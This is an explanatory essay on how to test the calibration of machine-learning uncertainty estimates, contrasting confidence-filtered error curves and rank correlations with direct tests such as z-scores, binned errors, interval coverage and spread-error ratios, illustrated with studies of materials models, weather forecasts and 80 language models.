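The best argument for inferring calibration from a falling error curve is that a calibrated model would produce one. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024), a review of models that simulate atoms, says that uncertainty and error should rise together in a well-calibrated model. It therefore lists rank correlation among the measures used to assess calibration, but recommends using it alongside more direct ones. *POINT²* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of polymers, uses only rank correlation and filtered curves to judge uncertainty estimates. Its reasoning is that removing the most uncertain predictions should reduce the error quickly if the uncertainties are reliable.

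Both are right that a calibrated model's error curve should fall, as long as its uncertainties vary. The mean squared error of the retained predictions equals the average of their u², where u is the stated uncertainty, and that average falls as the dispatcher removes the predictions with the largest u. If the stated uncertainties differ a lot and the curve is flat, something is wrong with them. Pernot gives an example in which simulated errors all come from one bell curve while the stated uncertainties range from 0.01 to 0.05. The filtered curve doesn't fall, and he rejects the uncertainties for that reason.

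A calibrated model with varying uncertainties produces a falling curve, but so does any model whose uncertainties are in the right order but have the wrong sizes. Suppose that, before seeing a curve, a dispatcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is calibrated, a 50% chance that its uncertainties have the right order but the wrong sizes, and a 30% chance that their order is useless. If the curve falls clearly on a large test set, the dispatcher can rule out a useless order. The chance of calibration rises from 20% to 20/70, or 29%, and the chance of wrong sizes rises from 50% to 71%. The odds between those two are still 2 to 5, because both kinds of model produce the same falling curve.

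A falling error curve gives some support to calibration, but only by ruling out models whose uncertainties are unrelated to their errors. Other evidence is needed to judge how likely the uncertainties are to be the wrong size, and for sampled predictions that evidence isn't encouraging. The spread leaves out observation noise and any error that all the samples share, and users can make it several times larger by changing a dropout rate or a temperature.

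Some authors may use "calibrated" loosely to mean that confidence rises when performance does. That is close to DeGroot and Fienberg's semi-calibration, and Li and colleagues' plot of error in ten bands of confidence supports a similar property for errors. A filtered curve alone is not enough to show this property, because the curve can keep falling even when one band of confidence has unusually large errors.

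### How high a rank correlation should be

Authors often summarise the relationship between confidence and error with Spearman's rank correlation. A perfectly calibrated model need not reach the maximum of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 is not necessarily a mediocre result.

Pernot (2022) points out in *Confidence curves for UQ validation* that the rank correlation between valid uncertainties and absolute errors typically reaches only about 0.5. A correlation of 1 would require the uncertainties to rank predictions exactly by their actual absolute errors, as an oracle would, which is not achievable because individual errors depend on chance.

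Model B's uncertainties are exactly right, and the hard orders have three times the typical error of the easy ones. Even so, if the dispatcher picks one order of each kind, the easy order will have the larger error about 20% of the time. The rank correlation over all the orders is 0.51 for model B and for models A and C, which rank the orders the same way. It is undefined for model D, whose uncertainties are all equal.

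The expected value depends on how much the uncertainties vary. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew random errors from bell curves whose widths were the stated uncertainties, so the uncertainties were right by construction. The table compares their results with Pernot's and with the delivery example.

| Uncertainties, all correct by construction | Rank correlation with absolute error |
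|---|---|
| Pernot's simulation, from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Model B, either 2 or 6 minutes | 0.51 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues, wide range | 0.55 |
| Rasmussen and colleagues, from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.31 |

A correlation around 0.5 is therefore typical, but the value depends on how widely the uncertainties vary. If they covered many orders of magnitude, chance would seldom change the order of the errors and the correlation could approach 1. If they were nearly equal, the correlation would be close to 0, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Rasmussen and colleagues consider a threefold range fairly realistic for chemical data, so a correlation of 0.31 is reasonable there.

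They also show that random variation in individual errors causes the low correlations. When they replaced each single error with the average of 100 errors drawn at the same uncertainty, the rank correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.99. Averaging can therefore make the correlation much higher even when the uncertainties are the same. The near-perfect correlations that Shu and Barati Farimani found for diffusion models were also calculated from averages.

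Weather forecasters face the same issue when they run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to predict the forecast's accuracy. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, note that the correlation between spread and accuracy need not be high even if the simulations sample every source of error correctly. They expect the correlation to be higher where the spread varies more from day to day, and the spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small.

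Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, give a limit for the ordinary linear correlation between the spread and the absolute error. They assume bell-curve errors and spreads whose logarithms also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation β. Under those assumptions, the correlation for a perfect set of simulations is

r = √(2/π) · √[(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²))].

As β grows, r approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, and can't exceed it. For real weather models, Grimit and Mass put β between 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53. A forecaster who demanded 0.9 would reject every possible system of this kind, including a perfect one. (This limit applies to linear correlation only.)

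Without such a reference value, researchers have interpreted similar rank correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues describe one group that got correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful proxy for error, and another that got 0.52 and took it as a reason not to trust the ranking. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest simulating errors from the stated uncertainties to find out what correlation to expect. Pernot uses the same idea to propose a reference for filtered curves.

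*Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) treats a higher rank correlation as evidence that a calibration method works. But a method that rescales the uncertainties without reordering them can't change the rank correlation, even if it turns model A into model B. If the correlation rises, the method has changed the order of the predictions, which may be useful but shows better ranking rather than better calibration.

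A rank correlation can even be too high for the stated uncertainties to be right. Model E's uncertainties are 4.46 and 4.48 minutes, and its rank correlation is 0.51, the same as model B's. If its errors came from bell curves with those two nearly identical widths, the correlation would be almost 0. The errors on easy and hard orders therefore differ in size far more than the uncertainties imply.

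## Tests that bear on calibration

To test calibration, the dispatcher needs the stated uncertainty u and the model's error e for each delivery. The test should use deliveries held out from both training and any adjustment of the uncertainties. To test the raw spread s, the dispatcher sets u = s.

### The mean squared z-score

The simplest test checks average calibration through the z-scores:

mean of (e/u)² = 1.

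A result of 4 means errors are typically twice as large as stated, and 0.25 means they are half as large. A result near 1 doesn't show that a model is calibrated at each level, since model E also gets a result near 1.

When u is the spread of only a few runs, the target is above 1, because some spreads are too small by chance and dividing by them produces very large z-scores. Pernot gives the target as (n − 1)/(n − 3) for n runs drawn from a bell curve. If the truth behaves like one more draw, the error in the samples' mean multiplies this target by 1 + 1/n. A perfect set of samples then gives 2.4 with five runs per order and 1.17 with 20, so a dispatcher who expected exactly 1 would wrongly reject it.

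A few extreme values can also distort the result. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) applied two tests of average calibration to nine published data sets from chemistry and materials science. One used the mean squared z-score, and the other compared the mean squared error with the mean squared uncertainty. The two tests gave different results for five of the nine sets. For the energies of 13,885 molecules, the mean squared z-score was 0.97, which passes, but the root-mean-square error was 26% larger than the root-mean-square uncertainty, which narrowly fails.

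A handful of huge uncertainties or errors can dominate the plain averages. Dividing each error by its own uncertainty reduces this problem, so Pernot recommends the z-score version, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In his simulations with the most extreme error distribution, the z-score test accepted correct uncertainties only 65% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. In a later collection of 33 data sets, one with a huge mean squared z-score still passed because its confidence interval was so wide.

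### Errors in bins

Comparing stated uncertainty with observed error in bins tests calibration at each level. With N bins, analysts compute for each bin j

RMV_j = √(mean of u² in bin j) and RMSE_j = √(mean of e² in bin j).

RMV stands for "root mean variance". A plot of RMSE against RMV should follow the diagonal. Levi and colleagues summarise the gaps as the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE:

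ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j.

Model E fails this test badly because its bins have errors of 2 and 6 minutes, while the stated uncertainties are about 4.5 minutes in both. A model that gives the same u for every prediction can pass, so Levi and colleagues also measure how much the stated uncertainties vary by dividing their standard deviation by their mean.

The ENCE is never zero on real data, even for a perfect model, because chance moves the error in each bin up or down and the absolute value makes both count as positive gaps. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, simulated 5,000 predictions with correct uncertainties and got an ENCE of about 5% with 36 bins. For normally distributed errors and M predictions split into N equal bins, chance contributes roughly √(N/(πM)). With 5,000 predictions, that is 2.5% for 10 bins and 8% for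 100, so an author could make a well-calibrated model look about three times better by using 10 bins instead of 100.

Pernot's remedy is to compute the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of the number of bins, and extend the line back to zero. For the molecular energies, the original researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins, and Pernot's line gave a remaining error of about 2% at zero. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) instead simulates thousands of calibrated data sets to find the value a calibrated model should get.

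Using too few bins can hide miscalibration. With 20 bins, Pernot found nothing wrong at the smaller uncertainties in predictions for perovskites, a family of crystals. With 30 bins, he found a group with stated uncertainties around 0.01 and errors of at most 0.00000001. The wider bins had mixed these predictions with others whose errors were larger.

### Intervals at several levels

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, test the whole predicted distribution instead of its standard deviation. For each of several probabilities p_j, such as 10%, 20% and so on, they count the share p̂_j of true values that fall at or below the stated p_j percentile. The calibration error is

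Σ w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²,

where the weights w_j can all be 1. Counting the true values between two percentiles gives the interval coverage.

Testing calibration at several confidence levels is better than testing at one, because a miscalibrated model can match a single level by accident. Model D's 95% intervals contain 93% of the true delivery times, which is close, but its 50% intervals would contain 63%.

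Passing the coverage test shows that the stated percentages are right over the whole test set. The test pools all the predictions, so even the forecaster that Levi and colleagues built from random widths passes. Analysts can instead count within bins of u, but the results are noisier. With 200 deliveries in a bin, chance alone can move the coverage of a 95% interval by about three points either way.

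Calculating an interval from a standard deviation requires assuming a shape for the error distribution, usually a bell curve. Pernot simulated errors with the right standard deviations but more extreme values than a bell curve produces. The variance of the z-scores was 0.96, close enough to 1 to pass, but the bell-curve intervals had the wrong coverage. A failed interval test can therefore mean that the standard deviations are wrong, the assumed shape is wrong, or both.

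Taking intervals directly from the samples avoids the assumption but needs enough samples. *EO-WM* (2026), on forecasting vegetation from satellite images, reports that 90% intervals from five samples of a general video model contained 38% of the true values. If the truth were one more draw, it would fall between the lowest and highest of five samples only four times in six, so intervals whose ends come from those samples can't be expected to contain more than 67% of the true values. The video model's coverage is much too low even against that limit, rather than the 90% the paper treats as ideal.

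### Probabilities in bins

For classifiers, the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Analysts sort the answers into bins by confidence, subtract the average confidence in each bin from its accuracy, and average the sizes of the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|.

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. A low ECE means that accuracy is close to confidence within each bin, on average.

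Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. For the classifier whose 60% answers were right 45% of the time and whose 90% answers were right 92% of the time, putting all the answers in one bin lets the underconfidence of the 90% answers offset some of the overconfidence of the 60% answers. Its ECE is 8.5 percentage points with a bin for each confidence, but 6.5 with a single bin. Narrow bins add noise, which raises ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers with confidence close to 80%, its ECE will be about 3 points with 10 equal bins and about 10 points with 100.

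Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) computed the ECE of networks sampled with dropout, using class probabilities averaged over the runs. They also proposed a version for entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in which answers with an uncertainty of 0.2 should be wrong 20% of the time. This target is questionable because a classifier with perfectly calibrated probabilities would fail to meet it. With two classes, an answer with a calibrated probability of 80% is wrong 20% of the time but has a scaled entropy of 0.72.

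### Scores that mix calibration with sharpness

A proper scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty, chosen so that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating what they really believe. The logarithmic score (also called the negative log-likelihood) for a bell-curve forecast is

½ [(e/u)² + ln u² + ln 2π].

The term (e/u)² is the squared z-score, which penalises uncertainties that are too small. The term ln u² penalises large uncertainties, so a model can't improve its score by making every u very large.

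For the same predictions, correct uncertainties give the best expected score. Model B scores 2.66 on average, while C, whose uncertainties are ten times too large, scores 4.47. But the score also rewards accuracy and sharpness. A model with errors half as large as B's but the same stated uncertainties would score 2.29, better than the perfectly calibrated B, even though its uncertainties would be twice as large as they should be. A better score therefore doesn't show better calibration when the predictions differ, and even when they are the same, the improvement may come from sharper uncertainties.

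Weather forecasters often prefer the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives the standard definition,

CRPS = ∫ [F(y) − 1{y ≥ x}]² dy,

where F(y) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than y, x is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For sampled forecasts, this equals the average distance from a sample to the truth minus half the average distance between two samples. (The second average includes each sample paired with itself, and researchers often leave those pairs out to correct for a small number of samples.) The paper explains "well-calibrated" as "ensemble mean close to the observation", but that describes accuracy. A forecast can be far from the truth and well calibrated if its stated uncertainty is correspondingly large.

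The best possible value of either score depends on how unpredictable the deliveries are, which the dispatcher doesn't know. The scores are useful for choosing between models, but there is no fixed value that a calibrated model should reach.

### When the measures disagree

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024), Lind, Xiong and colleagues compared four measures: AUSE, Spearman's rank correlation, Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error, and the logarithmic score. They generated synthetic data sets, so they could also score the true distribution.

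In one data set, each outcome was equally likely to lie close to either of two curves. An ensemble of five networks predicted a wide normal distribution centered midway between them. Where the curves were far apart, both the error and the predicted uncertainty were large.

| Forecast | AUSE | Calibration error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
| True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 |

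Lower is better in every column. The ensemble has a nearly perfect AUSE, far better than the truth's, but the truth correctly scores better on the other two measures. The ensemble's standard deviations may well have been the right size, since each outcome lay about as far from the midpoint as the curves did. However, its predicted distribution had the wrong shape, because it included values near the midpoint that almost never occurred. A z-score test could miss this error, but checking interval coverage at several levels would reveal it.

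The researchers found calibration error the most stable measure and the easiest to interpret, though all four measures stabilized with more than about 1,000 test points. They advise against Spearman's correlation, partly because theirs approached zero as the test set grew. That result is suspicious. On their data set with varying noise, the true uncertainties had a rank correlation of only 0.03, but the noise varied enough that the correlation with absolute error should have been about 0.5. Signed errors would give a value near zero, so the calculation may contain a mistake.

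Some later papers report several measures together. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an AI weather model, notes that its accuracy scores don't measure calibration and adds two separate checks that weather forecasters had used for decades. *EO-WM* reports CRPS, interval coverage and a comparison of spread with error.

### Turning the filtered curve into a test

A filtered curve becomes a calibration test if the researcher adds a second line. At each threshold t, keep the predictions with u ≤ t and compare their mean squared error with the mean of their stated variances, u². If the model is calibrated, then

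E[e² | u ≤ t] = E[u² | u ≤ t] for every t.

The reverse also holds. If the two sides are equal at every threshold, then e² − u² averages zero among predictions with u up to 3 minutes, and also among those with u up to 4. Subtracting the two totals shows that it also averages zero among those with u between 3 and 4 minutes. The same argument works for any range, however narrow, so the expected squared error must equal u² at essentially every level of u. Equality at all thresholds is therefore equivalent to calibration at each level, whereas equality at 100% retained shows only average calibration.

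The eight deliveries from the filtered-curve example can also illustrate the test. Both columns of results give root mean squares in minutes.

| Orders retained | Retained fraction | Observed error | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| A to D | 50% | 3.54 | 1.79 |
| A to F | 75% | 3.89 | 2.99 |
| A to H | 100% | 5.83 | 5.22 |

The observed error falls as the dispatcher filters by confidence, but it stays above the stated uncertainty throughout and is about twice as large at 50%. Doubling every spread would double the stated uncertainties and leave the observed errors unchanged, so the stated uncertainty would exceed the observed error at most thresholds. Eight orders are too few to reject the model, and order D alone accounts for more than half of the total gap in squared minutes.

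The plot can be unreliable at the end where all predictions are retained, for the same reason that the plain averages can be. Pernot recomputed his two tests of average calibration while removing up to 10% of the predictions, starting with those with the largest uncertainties. The result of the test that compares average error with average uncertainty moved outside its original confidence interval on three of the nine data sets, while the result of the z-score test stayed within its interval on all nine.

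### The same test for probabilities

For a classifier, the second line is the mean confidence of the retained answers. By the same argument as for errors, this mean equals the accuracy of those answers at every threshold if and only if the classifier is calibrated. Authors who publish accuracy above a confidence threshold already have the numbers to draw this line.

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) uses running totals instead of averages. It sorts the predictions by stated probability and computes

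C_k = (1/n) Σ (R_j − S_j), for the first k predictions,

where S_j is the stated probability and R_j is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a calibrated model, C_k stays close to zero. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) points out that this avoids choosing bins.

The slope of the line shows which predictions are miscalibrated. If events happen 10 percentage points less often than stated over a fifth of the predictions, the line falls by 0.02 across that fifth and is level where predictions are calibrated. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) applied the plot to a classifier's probabilities for 1,281,167 training images. The line was flat for the third of the images with probabilities of at least 0.97, so those probabilities were well calibrated, although the classifier as a whole was not.

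*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two single-number summaries of the plot: its largest distance from zero, and the difference between its highest and lowest points. Both can stay small if a model alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence over neighbouring ranges, so the plot itself is still useful.

### Simulating the curve that should appear

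How far apart can the lines for observed error and stated uncertainty be before the gap means something? Pernot's reference curve answers this by simulation:

1. For each stated uncertainty u, draw a random error from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation u.
2. Build a filtered curve from the simulated errors, using the root-mean-square error.
3. Repeat about 500 times.
4. Plot the average of the simulated curves and the band that contains 95% of them at each retained fraction, then add the real curve.

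The simulated errors are generated to have the stated sizes, so their average curve nearly matches the line for stated uncertainty described above. The simulation adds the band, which widens as fewer predictions remain. A real curve below the band means the uncertainties are too large, and one above it means they are too small. If the curve crosses the reference and leaves the band on both sides, the uncertainties are wrong for some predictions but could still be right on average.

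Pernot recommends the root-mean-square error because the average reference curve then depends only on the stated uncertainties. With the mean absolute error, the curve's height also depends on the shape of the error distribution. The width of the band around the reference curve depends on that shape with either measure, so a curve just outside the band isn't conclusive evidence of miscalibration.

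The oracle curve can't do this job, because it comes entirely from the actual errors and ignores the stated uncertainties.

Normalised curves, which divide the error at each point by the error over all predictions, fail as calibration tests for another reason. Every such curve starts at 1. Doubling all the errors wouldn't change the real curve, and doubling all the uncertainties wouldn't change the reference curve. A model that understates every uncertainty by half would therefore look perfectly calibrated.

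### Same curve, different calibration

Pernot tried his method on 2,040 predictions of how easily impurity atoms diffuse through solids. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Palmer and colleagues had published uncertainties for these predictions both before and after recalibration.

Before recalibration, the variance of the z-scores was 0.5, so the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about 1.4 (√2). Recalibration raised the variance to 0.96. The confidence-filtered error curves before and after recalibration were very similar, except at the smallest uncertainties, because recalibration kept the largest 60–70% of the uncertainties in the same order. Pernot's reference curve moved much closer to the actual error curve.

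He also tried dividing the original uncertainties by √2, which can't change the filtered curve. To compare the versions, he added up the distances between the real and reference curves at 100 retained fractions. If the uncertainties were correct, this total would exceed the value in the last column only 5% of the time.

| Uncertainties | Variance of z-scores | Distance from reference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
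| Original | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Recalibrated | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Original divided by √2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The original uncertainties fail by a wide margin and those divided by √2 pass, although both give exactly the same filtered curve. The recalibrated uncertainties still fail, despite a good average, because those below about 0.3, roughly half of the data set, don't match the errors. The result for the divided uncertainties is slightly optimistic, since Pernot took the factor √2 from the same predictions he tested. He also warns that a single factor wouldn't have worked on the other data sets he examined.

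### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have a routine check for sampled predictions. They compare the spread of the runs with the error of their average. *GenCast* (2023), a diffusion model for global weather, uses a common version of the ratio:

spread-error ratio = √((n + 1)/n) · (spread / root-mean-square error of the average).

Here n is the number of runs, and the spread is the square root of the average variance across them. The factor √((n + 1)/n) allows for the error in an average of only n runs, as in the formula s²(1 + 1/n). If the truth behaves like one more run, the ratio should be about 1. A ratio below 1 usually means the spread is too small, but a consistent warm or cold bias also lowers it by increasing the error.

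Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, report the ratio for HRRRCast, an AI weather model for the contiguous United States. They compared its diffusion version with one trained to minimise the CRPS, using ten runs of each. The diffusion version had too little spread for many variables, while the CRPS version's ratio was closer to 1 for most. Both had too little spread for rain and radar reflectivity. Carpenter and colleagues still see advantages in the diffusion version because its forecast storms are sharper and more coherent.

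*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the ratios for six variables. At the start of the forecast, they were between 0.43 and 0.68, so the spread was far too small. After one day they were between 0.91 and 1.10, and averages over days 1 to 10 were between 0.92 and 0.97, so the spread was roughly the right size. Whether a sampling method gives the right spread can therefore depend on how far ahead the forecast is.

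Published ratios aren't always comparable. *EO-WM* reports 0.58 for the general video model with five samples, but it divides the average standard deviation by the error without correcting for the number of samples, so even a perfect set would score at most about 0.91. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) uses average absolute distances instead of standard deviations. Its ratio is also 1 for a perfect set of runs, but a value of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing as 0.8 in a ratio based on standard deviations.

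*Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) calls a ratio of 1 "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for calibration. The ratio pools places and dates, so too much spread over the ocean can offset too little over mountains. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) applies the binned test to a toy model of the atmosphere, grouping forecasts by spread and comparing spread with error in each group. It also corrects for the number of runs.

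Forecasters also use rank histograms, which count how often the truth falls below all the runs, between the lowest two, and so on. Each position should be equally common. Too many cases at both ends mean the spread is too small, and too many at one end point to a consistent error in one direction. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, the truth fell in either end position in 3.1–5.5% of cases after one day, against an ideal of 4%. For one pressure-related variable, the truth was above all the runs in 3.6% of cases and below them all in 1.7%, because the forecasts were slightly too low. Like the ratio, rank histograms pool cases, so they have the same weakness.

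### Calibration for each kind of input

A model can be calibrated at every level of stated uncertainty and still badly misstate its uncertainty for particular kinds of input. Suppose it gives an uncertainty of 3 minutes to equal numbers of orders in the city centre and the suburbs. The root-mean-square error is 1 minute in the centre and 4.12 minutes in the suburbs. Over both districts it is √((1 + 17)/2) = 3 minutes, which matches the stated uncertainty. If the same holds at other levels, the model passes the binned test, the retained-error test and Pernot's reference curve. But if the errors follow a bell curve, about 15% of suburban orders would arrive outside their 95% delivery window, and windows in the centre would be three times as wide as necessary.

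Pernot calls calibration at each level of stated uncertainty "consistency" and calibration for each kind of input "adaptivity". To test adaptivity, the dispatcher groups the orders by district, time of day or another feature and computes the mean squared z-score in each group. It should be close to 1 in every group, but here it is 0.11 in the centre, where the stated uncertainties are too large, and 1.89 in the suburbs, where they are too small.

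Passing this test doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the uncertainties within each district varied randomly around a suitable value, each district's average could look right even though the largest and smallest uncertainties were wrong. The two properties need separate tests unless the uncertainty follows directly from the feature, for example by always rising with distance.

For classifiers, Laves and colleagues compute calibration error separately for each class, because overconfidence in one class can hide underconfidence in another. Images and molecules often have no single obvious feature to group by. Pernot suggests grouping by the predicted value instead, but warns that this can mislead when very different inputs get the same prediction.

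No dispatcher can test every possible group, and results from small groups are noisy. If a district has 30 deliveries and the errors follow a bell curve, a perfectly calibrated model's mean squared z-score will fall between 0.56 and 1.57 in 95% of cases. If the dispatcher tests 20 such districts, about one will fall outside that range by chance.

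## Studies that measured both filtering and calibration

Two sets of uncertainties in Pernot's diffusion data have the same filtered curve but different calibration, but Pernot made one set himself by dividing the other by √2. Several studies have instead measured both filtering and calibration in models as researchers trained them. Sometimes ranking and calibration improved together. In other cases, the uncertainties that ranked predictions best were among the worst calibrated. The studies cover too few kinds of task to show how often uncertainties do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

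### Three models of Curie temperature

A magnetic material loses its permanent magnetism above its Curie temperature. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) used a public data set to train three models to predict Curie temperature from chemical composition. They split the data at random ten times, training on 70% and testing on 30% each time, and averaged the results.

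- The Gaussian process outputs a mean and a standard deviation directly, including an allowance for noise.
- The bagged random forest is a set of 100 random forests trained on resampled data. Its stated uncertainty is the standard deviation of their predictions, so it is a pure spread.
- The dropout network makes 50 runs per material, and each run outputs a predicted temperature and a noise variance. The total uncertainty combines the spread of the predicted temperatures with the average noise variance, following the law of total variance.

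The calibration error in this study is the gap between an interval's stated confidence level and the share of true values inside it, averaged over many levels. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and a model whose intervals never contain the true value scores 0.5. Prediction errors and uncertainties are in kelvins (K).

| Uncertainty | Root-mean-square error | Typical stated uncertainty | Calibration error | Filtered curve |
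|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 125 | 45 | 0.254 | Steepest |
| Gaussian process | 123 | 159 | 0.099 | Flattest of the three models |
| Dropout network, total | 156 | 123 | 0.039 | Falls, more steeply than the Gaussian process |
| Dropout network, noise only | 156 | 117 | 0.055 | Close to the total |
| Dropout network, spread only | 156 | 36 | 0.256 | Falls, but flattest of the network's three |

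The random forest had the best filtered curve of the three models and by far the worst calibration. Its uncertainty estimates were better at identifying bad predictions, but they understated how large the errors were. Accuracy doesn't explain the better curve, because the forest's mean absolute error over all predictions was 76 K, almost the same as the Gaussian process's 79 K.

How far off is a calibration error of 0.254? The levels run evenly from 0 to 100%, so the average interval should contain the true value half the time. The forest was overconfident, and if its coverage fell short at every level, its average interval contained the true value only about a quarter of the time. The figure can also be turned into a size. Suppose the errors follow bell curves and every stated uncertainty is r times the correct one. The average coverage is then

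(2/π) · arctan(r),

which is 0.5 when r = 1. An average coverage of 0.246 gives r = 0.41, so the forest's spreads would need to be about two and a half times as large. The Gaussian process was underconfident, and its error of 0.099 corresponds to uncertainties about 37% too large.

Wager and colleagues write in their methods section that a steeper curve means a "more reliable and well-calibrated" uncertainty estimate. They call the forest's curve surprising and inconsistent with its poor calibration, but the result is surprising only if the curve is supposed to measure calibration. They suggest that the forest's uncertainties were sharp enough for ranking. Sharpness can't be the reason, because rescaling the spreads would change the sharpness without changing the curve.

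### The dropout spread on its own

The last row of the table is the most relevant to anyone who uses 1/s as a confidence score, because it uses only the standard deviation of the 50 dropout runs. Dropping the materials with the largest spreads lowered the average error, so the spread passes the usual test. But the typical spread was 36 K, less than a quarter of the network's root-mean-square error of 156 K. A 95% interval based on that spread extends 70 K in each direction, which is less than even the network's average absolute error of 96 K.

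Most of the missing uncertainty was the noise term. Variances add, so the spread's standard deviation of 36, out of a total of 123, accounted for only about 8% of the total stated variance. Adding the noise that the network had learned to predict reduced the calibration error from 0.256 to 0.039. It also made the filtered curve steeper, but a reader could not have told from the curve for the spread alone that most of the variance was missing.

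How much too small the spread appears depends on the measure. The factor is 4.4 going by the root-mean-square error, but only 2.5 going by the calibration error and the arctangent formula. A minority of very large errors probably explains the difference, since a material that the network misses by 700 K adds a lot to the squared error but counts as only one miss for an interval. The total uncertainty shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with intervals that had nearly the right coverage but a root-mean-square error 27% larger than the typical stated uncertainty. The coverage figures also pool all the materials, so even the 0.039 doesn't establish that the uncertainties are right at each level.

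A raw dropout spread isn't always too small. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared dropout with an ensemble of ten networks on simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. There the dropout intervals reached full coverage, and it was the ensemble that understated its uncertainty, by more than a factor of two in coverage, even though its predictions were more accurate. (If full coverage means that every true value fell inside, the dropout intervals were probably too wide.)

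### Back to judging by the curve

Wager and colleagues then applied the same three kinds of model to about 300 neodymium magnet compositions, each measured at five temperatures. This time they relied on filtered curves and did not report calibration errors. The Gaussian processes were the most accurate models for both predicted properties, but their filtered curves rose instead of falling, and the researchers called their uncertainties meaningless. That is a fair judgment of how well the uncertainties ranked the predictions, but the curves don't show whether they were also the wrong size. Nearly constant uncertainties, like those of model D, can be calibrated without ranking predictions by their likely error.

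They also described a dropout network as "very well-calibrated" because the curves for its total uncertainty, its noise term and its spread all fell quickly. The three can't all be calibrated, because the square of the total is the sum of the squares of the other two, and all three are compared with the same errors. Unless one component is negligible, at most one of the three can be the right size. The researchers had also picked this network's design partly because it had the steepest curve in their repeated tests, which probably makes the curve look somewhat better than it would on new magnets.

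### Eighty language models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared ranking and calibration on a much larger scale. They tested 80 models, with between 0.6 billion and 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They took three confidence measures from a single answer:

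- the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote;
- a percentage that the model stated when asked how confident it was;
- hedging language such as "probably" or "might", which a separate language model converted into a score.

For each measure, the researchers computed the expected calibration error with ten bins and the AUROC, then checked whether models with better calibration also had better AUROC. The rank correlation between the two was generally low, and close to zero for hedging language. For example, judged by its hedging, Phi-4-reasoning had a calibration error of 0.064 but an AUROC of only 0.601, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The smallest Qwen3 base model had a larger calibration error, 0.321, but a better AUROC, 0.784.

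Part of that result comes from formatting. Small models often didn't follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judging model tended to score such answers as very uncertain. Many of those answers were also wrong, so the small models got a high AUROC without being able to estimate their own reliability. The researchers also discarded 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

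In the full results for stated percentages, however, the two properties tend to improve together. Gemma-2b had a calibration error of 0.767 and an AUROC of 0.504, while the largest Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode had 0.025 and 0.778. But accuracy accounts for much of the variation in calibration error. Gemma-2b answered 14.8% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy and calibration error add up to 0.915. The same sum is 0.929 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.905 for the large Qwen3 model, and near 0.9 for most of the others. This pattern would appear if nearly every model's stated confidence averaged about 90%, regardless of its accuracy. A model that always states 90% becomes better calibrated by getting more answers right, so a comparison of calibration error across 80 models partly measures their accuracy.

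### When sampled answers do well on both

Tao and colleagues also tried a sampling-based measure on the Qwen3 models. They sampled ten more answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the original answer as the confidence score. The table compares this measure with hedging language on the same models.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Calibration error, agreement | AUROC, agreement | Calibration error, hedging | AUROC, hedging |
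|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.334 | 0.628 | 0.356 | 0.763 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.299 | 0.698 | 0.337 | 0.778 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.258 | 0.735 | 0.328 | 0.743 |
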